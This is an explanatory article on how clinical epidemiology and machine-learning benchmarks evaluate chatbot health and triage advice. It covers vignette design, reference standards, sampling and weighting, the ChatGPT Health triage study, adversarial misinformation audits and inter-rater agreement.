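# Clinical epidemiology and the evaluation of chatbot behaviour: what its methods add and what they miss

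## How clinical researchers and machine-learning researchers test chatbots

Clinical epidemiology is the part of epidemiology that informs decisions about individual patients. Clinical epidemiologists count disease in populations, as other epidemiologists do, and use the counts to work out how well a diagnostic test performs or what usually happens to people with a given condition. The virologist John R. Paul coined the term in 1938. Health-services research, which took shape in North America in the 1960s, studies how people get care, what it costs and how they fare afterwards.

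Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers from both fields have used these methods to test chatbots. A chatbot is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply. Machine-learning researchers, who build such models and study them as software, already had their own tests. Both groups now ask the same systems medical questions, and one reason to do so is that the public uses chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for this purpose in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

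### Clinical terms

A cross-sectional study measures its subjects once, within a short period. *Cross‐Sectional Studies* (Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of estimating what share of US adults had periodontitis, a gum disease, on 1 December 2014. Researchers define the population, examine a random sample of it and report the proportion with the disease. The design is efficient and describes a population well at one point in time, but it is weak for studying causes because researchers observe the supposed cause and effect together.

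With a chatbot, it is less obvious what population the sample represents. The sample usually consists of vignettes, which are short written patient cases used to test clinicians or chatbots. In 2015, before ChatGPT existed, Semigran and colleagues ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers, the websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and suggest what to do. Fifteen vignettes described emergencies, fifteen described problems for an ordinary appointment, and fifteen described ailments that people could manage at home. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) classes this as a "vignette cross-sectional study". Most later studies copied the procedure with small changes, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026).

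The task in such tests is triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the correct answer, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. The correct answer comes from a reference standard. For ordinary medical tests, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for an error-free method. A vignette has no patient to examine, so researchers usually rely on expert judgement or a clinical guideline. In the 2015 study, two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements.

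Once a reference standard exists, researchers can calculate the chatbot's sensitivity, which is the share of true emergencies that it sends to hospital, and its specificity, which is the share of other cases that it does not send there. Each percentage comes from a limited number of cases and would differ somewhat with another set, so researchers put a confidence interval around it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value.

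A vignette study measures a chatbot's answers, so researchers need a randomised trial to measure what happens to the people who use it. In a randomised trial, they assign participants by chance, for instance to use a chatbot or to do without one. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

### Machine-learning terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare them. MedQA, a prominent medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations. OpenAI's models have scored above 95% on it, according to a US Food and Drug Administration review, *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025). A computer can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but free text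 is harder, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. In HealthBench, for example, a judge applies a written rubric to replies in 5,000 health conversations.

Patients who use a chatbot through an app or website are using the deployed system, which is the model together with its hidden instructions, tools, filters and settings. Researchers can often bypass the app by using an API, a programming interface through which software sends requests to the model. An API makes large tests practical and lets researchers fix settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects each answer. It may also leave out things the company added to the app.

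Researchers also need to be careful with model names. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version, so a researcher who tests the same alias in March and in June may have tested two different models.

### One question, two workflows

Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether a chatbot sends people with emergencies to hospital. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) followed the clinical pattern, while CARE-Bench is a benchmark.

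| | Clinical study: Cai and colleagues | Benchmark: Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A team based mainly in Beijing hospital urology departments | Researchers at Harvard and the University of Technology Sydney |
| What they tested | Six chatbots, through their web interfaces | Eleven models |
| Cases | 50 vignettes, each submitted three times | 500 cases, of which 123 formed the final test |
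| Source of the correct answer | Two urologists, with a third to settle disputes | Existing medical dialogues, relabelled by an LLM and human reviewers |
| Who scored the answers | The urologists | GPT-5.5, with a fixed codebook |
| Main figure | Accuracy, with confidence intervals | Macro-F1, an average over four kinds of advice |
| Publication | Journal article | Preprint |

The urologists based their vignettes on European guidelines and on questions that patients had asked online. The vignettes covered ten conditions, including testicular torsion and urinary retention, and half described patients who needed immediate emergency care. Some contained misleading cues, such as a patient who played down the symptoms. On 15 August 2026 the team submitted each vignette in Chinese, with no added instruction, as the only message in a new conversation, and collected 900 answers. Two urologists with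 more than ten years' experience had already decided which level of care each patient needed: the emergency department, a routine outpatient visit or observation at home. They then sorted every answer into the same three levels and rated its quality and the severity of any medical error.

The chatbots recognised most emergencies, with sensitivity ranging from 93.33% to 100%. Cai and colleagues point out that a chatbot that told everyone to go to the emergency department would also reach 100%, but would classify only half the cases correctly. Their main measure was therefore accuracy across all three levels. The best chatbot, Qwen, reached 94.00% (95% confidence interval 88.00 to 98.67) and the worst, Claude, 80.67% (70.67 to 89.33). After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, no chatbot differed significantly from any other. With only fifty cases, the study could describe the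 six products but not rank them with any confidence.

The urologists also found a problem that a triage score would have missed. One vignette described a man whose foreskin had been trapped behind the glans for four hours, with signs of a failing blood supply. Two chatbots correctly recommended the emergency department but then gave detailed instructions for treating the condition by hand, which both raters judged unsafe. Across the study, 3.1% of answers contained an error that the urologists classed as dangerous.

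Hua and colleagues began with published collections of medical dialogues and consultations. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rewrote each dialogue or consultation as a patient's messages in one to three stages, checked the draft against the source and revised it. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases that this process flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. At each stage, the tested model received only what the patient had disclosed so far, and the right response had one of four labels: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

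GPT-5.5 also scored the answers. Without access to the correct label, it coded which of the four actions each answer communicated, and people audited its coding of 120 responses. The researchers used 377 cases to develop prompts and check the scorer, and reserved 123 for the test. They left about half of those 123 out of the public repository to keep them from leaking.

Their main score is macro-F1. For each label, an F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that label with the share of cases deserving the label that it caught. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all the labels, so a model cannot do well by handling only the most common one. When the models saw only the patient's words, they scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to between 46.9 and 63.4. Even with that instruction,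 only 33.5% of answers asked for more information when that was the right move.

Cai and colleagues also report a macro-F1, of 85.73%, but it isn't comparable with these figures, even though the formula is the same. Their vignettes covered one specialty and gave the patient's whole story at once, and the study had no label for cases where the chatbot should ask a question first.

Machine-learning research can be published faster than clinical research, but the larger difference is how much work it takes to test a new model. Researchers can post a preprint as soon as they have written it, while a journal article has to wait for editors and reviewers. The urology study appeared on 27 October 2026, only 73 days after the testing, which is quick for a journal. Other clinical work takes far longer. When a new model is released, Hua and colleagues can run the same cases through the same scorer,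 whereas the urologists would have to read and rate another 150 answers for each new chatbot.

### How the clinical literature grew

Early clinical studies often tested chatbots with examination questions. By February 2023 researchers had reported that language models could pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and reports on radiology board examinations followed in May. In *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) collected 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023. In 53, researchers set examination questions, and in 80 they asked medical professionals to rate the answers. The other nine combined the approaches in some way.

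Most of these studies were small. Among those with expert ratings, the most common design used 50 or fewer questions and two raters. In about three-quarters of the examination studies, and about 70% of the rated ones, each question was asked only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Journal publishing adds to the delay. The review itself, for example, appeared in November 2024, more than a year after its search ended in September 2023.

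Other reviews included more studies. *The application of large language models in medicine* (Meng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 550, but its inclusion rules differed, so the increase from 142 to 550 does not measure growth. Bedi and colleagues examined 519 evaluations and found that 5% used data from real patient care, as reported in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Trials were even rarer. In late 2024, *Large language models in medicine* counted 22 under way and 5 published.

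Vignettes remain common. Of the 31 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026), 22 were cross-sectional and 21 used vignettes or curated cases. Larger studies of real records have begun to appear. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used 39,375 records from a hospital in Thessaloniki to compare seven models with the urgency levels that emergency physicians had assigned at the time. The best models matched the physicians in 61.7% of cases. That is well below the urology results, though this study used a five-level scale, covered every kind of emergency patient, and did not tidy the cases into vignettes.

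### What reviewers of methods now recommend

Recent reviews set much higher standards than the studies of 2023 met. McKinney and colleagues want researchers to fix their outcomes in advance, run each case repeatedly and name a locked model version. They accept LLM judges if people check a sample of the scores. Ideally, the judge should also come from a different model family than the systems under test, because models can be strongly biased towards their own family's output. Practice lags behind this advice. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 powered both a triage tool and the judge that scored it, although human evaluators also used the same scorecard.

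Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and describe a shift from testing knowledge to testing practice. Kopka and Feufel treat vignettes as a screening stage. They recommend using at least 45 vignettes, representative of the problems people bring to such tools, with two panels of physicians to set the correct answers. They say tools that do well should go on to studies with users and then to a clinical trial. For studies of clinicians working with language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call for preregistered trials at several centres, within ordinary working routines.

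### Different aims

Much of the difference in method comes from a difference in purpose. Clinical researchers usually want to know whether a product is safe for the people who will use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, tested a single product, ChatGPT Health, and found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), this finding drew considerable public and policy attention. To judge safety, it makes sense to test the product patients actually use and have specialists check its answers for danger. It also matters who the patients are, because a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with how patients present, as Bossuyt and colleagues stress.

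Benchmark builders usually want to rank models or improve them. A developer with two candidate versions needs to know within a week which one is better, so a careful evaluation of one product is of little use if it arrives after the decision. The developer also needs the same items and scoring for both versions. Garcia and colleagues consider such head-to-head comparison the main advantage of benchmarks, and they add that public rankings help people choose a model for a given task. However, a hospital learns little about its own patients from a model's rank.

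Some studies serve both purposes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) combined a benchmark format with clinicians' judgements of how urgent the vignettes were. Under-triage occurred in 5.5% of the emergency trials, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Researchers needed to compare many chatbots to see this trade-off, and they needed a clinical standard of urgency to understand what it meant for patients.

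## Choosing the questions to ask

An epidemiologist who wants to know how common something is first defines a population and then looks for a sampling frame, a list of everyone in it, such as a city's register of residents or a hospital's record of last year's admissions. Researchers who draw names from the list at random give every person a known chance of selection, which lets them apply the sample's result to the whole population. If the list is incomplete, readers can at least work out who is missing.

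For a chatbot, the matching population would be all the health questions people send it over some period, in their own words. Only the company that runs the chatbot has that list. Outside researchers rarely see it, so they write questions, borrow them or have a language model generate them. The percentage they report describes that selected set of questions.

### Substitutes for a sampling frame

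Clinicians who write vignettes usually start from a condition and its guidelines. They control every fact in the case and can specify the right answer in advance, but the cases are unusually tidy. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) put 60 standardised questions about painful diabetic nerve damage to five chatbots. It lists what its questions left out: incomplete histories, follow-up questions, emotional context and information that changes along the way.

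Benchmark builders tend to use large existing collections, such as the board examinations behind MedQA or the published dialogues behind CARE-Bench. The mix of questions therefore depends on what material was available, and builders who use examination questions don't claim that patients ask them.

Some clinical researchers look for a substitute for the missing list. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026) started with 34 candidate questions from search data about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, and kept 17 after removing duplicates and unrelated items. These questions have some link to what the public looks up, but a search phrase is not a message to a chatbot, and counting each question once ignores how often people ask it.

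Researchers can also construct a population of questions. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, described each mental-health question by its user, topic, situation and tone. They sampled a value for each from lists with set probabilities and had GPT-4o turn each combination into a single message. After screening out implausible ones, they sent 2,075 messages to Llama 3.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and human annotators labelled the answers. The model left out something clinically necessary or important for safety in 13.2% of all answers and in 36.2% of answers to questions about crisis and suicidality.

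Crisis questions made up about 8% of that set. If they had made up half of it, the same model's overall omission rate would have been about 24%. Ni and colleagues knew how likely each kind of question was to enter their set, as a survey statistician would, but they had chosen most of those probabilities themselves rather than observing them among users.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on patient cases from 9 to 11 January, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

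The team wrote 30 scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data, meaning laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. This produced 60 vignettes. The researchers then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details:

- the patient's race, Black or white
- the patient's gender, man or woman
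- an anchoring remark, in which family or friends played down the symptoms, present or absent
- an access barrier, meaning some obstacle to getting care, present or absent

Sixty vignettes in 16 variants gave 960 messages. The team sent each one in a new conversation and recorded one response.

Three physicians independently used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted a single level of urgency in half of the vignettes, the "clear" cases, and either of two neighbouring levels in the rest, the "edge" cases. The main results come from the 480 responses to clear cases.

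| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 35.2% and 48.4% are accuracy rates, but some news coverage reported them as failure rates. The failure rates are 64.8% and 51.6%, shown in the adjacent columns. For patients who should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, 35 of the chatbot's 160 responses recommended the emergency department, which was the only more urgent option. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrongly told readers that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room.

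The top row depends heavily on which complaints the team picked. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounts for 31 of its 83 over-triaged responses. The row also depends on whether the scenarios included objective data. ChatGPT Health correctly advised 65.6% of the home-care patients to stay at home when it had objective data, but only 4.7% when it had symptoms and history alone. Most people typing a question at home have no test results, so the lower figure may be nearer to ordinary use, at least for these four complaints.

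### Two conditions behind the emergency figure

The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. Because the 64 cases were variations on two patients, they also provide less information than 64 different patients would.

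This row excludes other serious conditions in the study. Appendicitis, deep vein thrombosis and upper gastrointestinal bleeding were all edge cases, for which the physicians accepted advice either to go to the emergency department or to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the 12 edge scenarios where either answer was accepted, 99.5% of responses were acceptable.

On 27 January, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, there were 33 failures in 192 responses, or 17.2%.

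Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that the chatbot recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness will progress. Its explanations for asthma fit this account. They repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. Still, the inference is based on two medical conditions, and the chatbot handled one of them correctly most of the time.

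The 17.2% figure is no better an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the six conditions are not a sample of the emergencies that users describe. Ten more textbook cases, all answered correctly, would lower the figure to 6.4%. The asthma result is more reliable. In January 2026, given this patient and this form of question, ChatGPT Health usually advised waiting a day or two when it should have sent the patient to hospital.

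Adding scenarios changed another of the study's findings. ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one original scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The results seemed to be suppressing the banner. After a journal reviewer asked for more cases, the team wrote five more scenarios. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and in two scenarios it appeared more often with laboratory results than without them.

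The researchers gave up the simple explanation and described the banner as unpredictable. They also described it as inverted relative to severity, since it appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method of suicide (25 of 128 responses) than for those who had (16 of 96). With seven scenarios, that gap is too small to establish an inverse pattern, but the evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger.

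### What the variants can show about causes

Comparing variants of the same vignette is the strongest part of the design. The design is factorial, meaning that it combines every setting of each factor with every setting of the others. Eight of a vignette's 16 messages contain the anchoring remark and eight do not, and the two groups have the same mix of race, gender and access barriers. If the advice differs between them by more than chance, the remark is the cause. It would be harder to isolate the remark's effect in records of real conversations, since people who mention a reassuring relative may also be less ill or describe their symptoms differently.

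In edge cases, 13.3% of responses departed from the baseline advice with the anchoring remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Of the 40 departures in the two groups combined, 21 were towards less urgent care. The remark had no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases.

The study found no significant effect of race either, but Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few failures to rule out a clinically meaningful difference. Among clear cases needing care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about white patients. The messages also stated race only when the patient was Black, so the comparison mixes the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all. To separate the two, the team would have needed messages that said "white".

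Without any sampling frame, the variants can show that a remark changes the advice, but not how often it would do so among real users. That depends on how many of them have borderline symptoms and a relative telling them not to worry.

### Weighting results to a population of users

Epidemiologists have a standard way to carry results from a sample with one make-up over to a population with another. They call it standardisation, and they often use it to compare death rates in a country with many old people and a country with few. They divide the population into groups, or strata, measure the rate in each stratum, and weight each rate by the stratum's share of the population:

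population rate = sum of (share of users in each stratum × failure rate in that stratum)

For ChatGPT Health, the natural strata are the four levels of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on how users divide among them, so the following shares are invented purely to show the calculation. Suppose that 70% of users should stay at home, 20% should see a doctor in the next few weeks, 9% should see one within 24 to 48 hours and 1% should go to the emergency department. With the study's failure rates, the results are:

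under-triage = (0.70 × 0) + (0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.09 × 1.2%) + (0.01 × 51.6%) ≈ 1.9%

over-triage = (0.70 × 64.8%) + (0.20 × 0.8%) + (0.09 × 21.9%) + (0.01 × 0) ≈ 47.5%

Without weighting, the under-triage rate in the study's clear cases is 9.0% and the over-triage rate is 24.8%. In the invented population, the under-triage rate is about a fifth as high and the over-triage rate nearly twice as high, although the chatbot behaves in the same way. In that population, its most common error would be sending healthy people to the doctor.

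The 1.9% also includes errors that differ greatly in seriousness. About two-thirds are people who should have seen a doctor within weeks but were told to monitor themselves at home. Missed emergencies account for about half a percentage point, or roughly one user in 200. A safety assessment would need to report missed emergencies separately.

The result also depends on the vignette version. If none of the invented users had objective data, the same calculation would give about 2.5% under-triage and 69.8% over-triage.

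Standardisation corrects the balance between strata but not a poor choice of cases within a stratum. The calculation above treats every emergency as equally likely to be asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis. Suppose instead that each made up 5% of emergencies, and that ChatGPT Health handled the other 90% as well as it handled the four textbook conditions. The failure rate among emergencies would then be 5.2%. These shares are also invented, and the assumption about the other 90% is generous. A real estimate would require many more emergency conditions and some evidence of how often users describe each one.

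### How patients word their questions

Even with the right mix of illnesses, a vignette may not read like a message from a patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their results are probably a lower bound on errors, because their cases were complete and well organised and the chatbot is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts that real users give.

Their own emergency results give some reason to doubt this. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56.2% of the emergency messages with objective data and 46.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For diabetic ketoacidosis, it told the patient to go to hospital every time it was given only symptoms and history, and all five of its failures came when the message also included test results.

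In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partially replicated the study on other models and got different results when they changed the answer format. They also reject the lower-bound argument, pointing out that patients misreport symptoms as well as leaving them out, but that in an ordinary conversation the chatbot can ask about whatever is unclear. Nobody can tell in advance whether the patients' errors or the chatbot's questions would have the larger effect. OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the study's prompt did tell the chatbot to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

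In a mental health study, Ni and colleagues compared answers with omissions to answers without them, after matching the questions on user, topic and tone. The questions that led to omissions were longer, averaging 21.6 words against 12.9, and harder to read. If that holds elsewhere, a test made up of short, clear questions will make a model look better than it is.

### Questions written to mislead

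Some researchers use adversarial prompts, which are questions worded to push a chatbot towards a bad answer. Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, used them to audit ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They collected the answers in February 2025, and *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026.

The researchers chose five subjects in which misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They asked every chatbot ten questions on each subject, which produced 250 answers in all. Some questions were closed, with a defined and often single correct answer, while others were open and usually called for a list. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the questions resembled common health queries and familiar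 pieces of misinformation. Two experts in each subject graded the answers. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly receive ineffective treatment or come to harm.

By this standard, the experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They declined to answer only twice. When the researchers asked for scientific references, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

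The overall quality of answers did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but Grok gave more highly problematic answers than would be expected by chance. BMJ Group reported in its press release that Grok gave 29 such answers out of 50. That figure is almost certainly Grok's total for both problematic grades, because all five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic answers and the paper's statistics show a modest excess for Grok.

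The audit shows that five widely used chatbots would give bad advice on these subjects when a question invited it. This matters because people who have come across a false claim often ask about it in leading terms. However, the audit does not show that half of chatbots' health answers are bad, because nobody knows what share of real questions are leading. The researchers say their approach may have overstated the problem. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* makes the general claim in its headline and reports this caveat near the end.

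The balance of open and closed questions also affects the total. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports 40 highly problematic answers to open questions and nine to closed ones. Counting both grades of problematic answer, the rate was about 59% for open questions and 40% for closed ones. People often ask chatbots for options or explanations, as eWeek notes, so the closed questions may have made the chatbots look better than they would in ordinary use. The leading wording probably made them look worse, and we can't work out the net effect from the data. Even the ranking of subjects assumes that the questions were equally leading in each.

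### Questions taken from real use

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used something much closer to a sampling frame. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers physicians' clinical questions, gave the researchers access to more than seven million questions that US physicians had submitted between 7 and 14 June 2026. The researchers excluded follow-up messages, questions in languages other than English, questions that might identify a patient, and tasks such as translation. They then drew 100 questions in each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without. A language model lightly rewrote the questions to protect privacy. The final set contains the 620 questions that received at least one rating.

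Readers can therefore say that the questions represent opening messages in English from US physicians to one product in one week. No comparable description exists for a set of clinician-written vignettes. The 620 questions still differ from the week's traffic as a whole, because drawing equal numbers from each specialty gives small specialties more weight than they have in practice, and removing follow-up messages leaves out problems that arise later in a conversation.

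In total, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had produced them. The systems were OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than its competitor's, by 24.7 percentage points.

They also judged answers to 187 questions from HealthBench. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 262 physicians first listed types of situation for HealthBench, and its makers then generated synthetic conversations from them. On those questions, OpenEvidence's margin fell to 14.1 points. The systems and the procedure were the same, so the source of the questions probably explains much of the change. Feng and colleagues also discuss another evaluation, with questions from a business version of ChatGPT, in which general-purpose tools did better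 than OpenEvidence. They suggest the different questions as one possible reason, along with different graders and scoring.

Comparing these results with the *BMJ Open* audit does not show that real questions produce fewer errors. The physicians said which of two answers they preferred, and the better of two answers can still be unsafe. The questions came from physicians, who know what to ask and which details matter, while the audit imitated questions from the public. The survey results themselves also call for caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey and its own product came first, although academics with no ties to the company analysed the results. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation.

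### Why researchers still test rare cases

A random sample of real questions is a poor way to find rare dangers. If 1% of users had an emergency, as in the invented population above, a sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten emergencies, and a fault that affected one emergency in 20 would probably not show up. Researchers have to look for such faults deliberately with a stress test, which concentrates on the cases where failure is most likely or would do the most harm.

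A failure rate that looks negligible in a table can still matter to public health if enough people use the chatbot. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). If one in 1,000 of them described an emergency and the chatbot wrongly told 1% of those people to wait, 400 people a day would get that advice. Both rates are invented, and the 40 million use ChatGPT as a whole, whereas ChatGPT Health was open to only a limited number of users when the study came out.

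A journal reviewer objected to Ramaswamy and colleagues' emphasis on emergencies, arguing that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours and does not turn emergencies away. They added that OpenAI had made emergency referral one of the themes of HealthBench, so the company evidently expects its models to handle such cases.

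Survey researchers do something similar when they recruit extra people from a small minority to have enough of them to study. They then weight the results using the group's known share of the population. Researchers who stress-test chatbots usually skip the weighting because they do not know how common each kind of question is in real use. *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to include any available data on how people use ChatGPT Health, and the team replied that it had none.

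## Deciding which answers count as wrong

Before researchers can report an error rate, they have to decide what the right advice is for each case and what advice the chatbot gave. Clinical researchers usually have clinicians make both judgements. They also follow procedures that stop one person's opinion, or a preference for one product, from determining the result.

### How clinicians score answers

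Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, followed these procedures closely. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about respiratory health to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, asking each question twice and collecting 900 answers.

A panel of five clinicians, including two respiratory and two emergency physicians, set the reference standard by writing a marking scheme for every question. Each scheme listed the points a complete answer needed, the warning signs it had to mention, the mistakes that could harm a patient and the acceptable range of urgency. The panel finished all the schemes before anyone put a question to a chatbot, so nobody could adjust the right answer after seeing the results.

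Two respiratory physicians then scored the answers independently, so that neither could defer to the other. They were also blinded, so they did not know which chatbot had produced each answer. A colleague who did no scoring had removed the product names, formatting and dates and shuffled the order. Blinding matters because a physician who distrusts a company may judge its product more harshly. Perfect blinding is hard with chatbots because a regular user may recognise a product's style. For example, the median length of ChatGPT's answers was 182 words, compared with 139 for Grok's.

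The two raters had practised on 70 answers to other questions. When they disagreed about urgency, a serious safety error or whether an answer was acceptable overall, a third, senior physician decided.

The team also needed a rule for conditional advice, because chatbots often mention several levels of care in one answer. A reply might tell someone with a cough to book a routine appointment but go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult. The raters counted only the advice that applied to the symptoms in the question, so they would have recorded this reply as routine care.

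An answer counted as acceptable only if it was accurate and safe, mentioned all the essential warning signs and recommended care no less urgent than the panel's range allowed. On the 50 questions that described emergencies, 78% of ChatGPT's first answers were acceptable, compared with 68% of Gemini's and 58% of Grok's.

### Measuring agreement

If two raters often disagree, a chatbot's error rate depends on which of them the researchers happened to recruit. The plain percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because raters who give the same verdict most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

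kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose that two physicians read the same 100 answers and each calls 20 of them unsafe. They agree that 12 are unsafe and that 72 are safe, so their observed agreement is 84%. If each had picked 20 answers at random, both would have called an answer unsafe 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20) and safe 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80). Expected agreement is therefore 68%, and:

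kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these physicians achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. That describes their agreement better than 84% does, because they agreed on only 12 of the 28 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale, such as levels of urgency, because it penalises a one-level disagreement less than a three-level one. Xiao and colleagues' raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.89 for urgency and 0.82 for safety.

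Many chatbot studies have a weaker basis for deciding which answers are wrong. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the answers. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Researchers commonly devised their own scoring rubrics, so two studies that both report "accuracy" may have measured different things.

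### When raters agree and may still be wrong

Kappa measures agreement between raters, so it cannot reveal a mistake they all make. For example, three physicians who had learned the same outdated rule would agree perfectly even though the rule made them all wrong.

The three physicians who set the reference standard for the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. All three co-wrote the paper, and one of them, lead author Ashwin Ramaswamy, had compiled the guidelines for each scenario, with 85 citations in all. Medical Economics described them as "three independent physicians", but only their ratings were independent. The kappa measures agreement among three colleagues who had read the same guidelines, and it gives little indication of what an outside panel would have decided.

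This matters most for the asthma case, which accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The version with test results describes a patient with low oxygen, reduced airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines in their supplementary information to argue that this combination signals approaching respiratory failure. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient to the emergency room, according to Medical Economics.

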